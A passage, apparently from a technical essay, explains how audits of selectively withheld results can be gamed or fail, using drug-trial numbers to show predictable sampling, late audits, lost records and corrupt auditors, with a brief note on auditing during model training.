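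An audit that the reporter can predict may be worse than no audit. Suppose the auditor always checks patients whose ID numbers end in 7. Treatment A has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have such numbers, and 60 of those 100 are successes. The reporter hides 30 of the 40 failures in this group and 270 successes among the other 900 patients. This withholds 30% of the results in each group, so the missing results don't look selective.

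The auditor finds 30 failures, and the learner concludes that all 300 withheld results are failures. It estimates A's success rate at 330 out of 1,000, or 33%. The naive average would have been 330 out of 700, or 47%, which is closer to the true 60%.

The auditor should therefore draw the sample only after the reporting deadline, using random numbers that neither side controls. The learner must treat every result missing at the deadline as withheld, even if the reporter hands it over as soon as it is selected. Counting such a result once, like an ordinary report, instead of 1/a times would bias the estimate again.

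### Late, failed and dishonest audits

A late audit still corrects the error, but people act on it in the meantime. If doctors choose B for 10,000 patients a year while they wait for an audit of A, about 1,000 fewer patients are cured for each year of delay. The FDA approved Prozac, the earliest drug in the antidepressant study, in December 1987, and Turner and colleagues published their comparison 20 years later.

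In model training, a late audit may also be out of date because the model keeps changing. Moya and colleagues point out that a correction that reduces one version's errors may be less effective on a later version's errors, or even make them worse. Audits therefore have to continue throughout training.

Some audits find nothing because a patient has died or a record has been lost. The learner can apply worst-case bounds to only those cases. If an auditor looks for all 300 of A's withheld results but cannot recover a fifth of them, A's success rate lies between 54% and 60%, which is still above B's. The ranking becomes uncertain only if a third or more are unrecoverable. The learner should not assume that the lost results resemble the recovered ones, because a hostile reporter who can destroy records will destroy those that would hurt it most.

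A corrupt auditor can do more damage than a corrupt reporter, because the learner multiplies every audited result by 1/a. With 30 audits of A's 300 withheld results, each audit counts for ten patients. An auditor who falsely records ten of the 30 successes as failures lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%. A reporter would have to falsify 100 results in a complete set to have the same effect.

If clinics sign their records, the auditor cannot alter a result and can only claim that it was unrecoverable. Such a claim widens the worst-case range, but the range still contains the true value. Without signatures, a second auditor can recheck part of the sample. If the second auditor rechecks five of the 30 audits, chosen at random and without the first auditor's influence, the chance of including at least one of the ten false ones is 89%.
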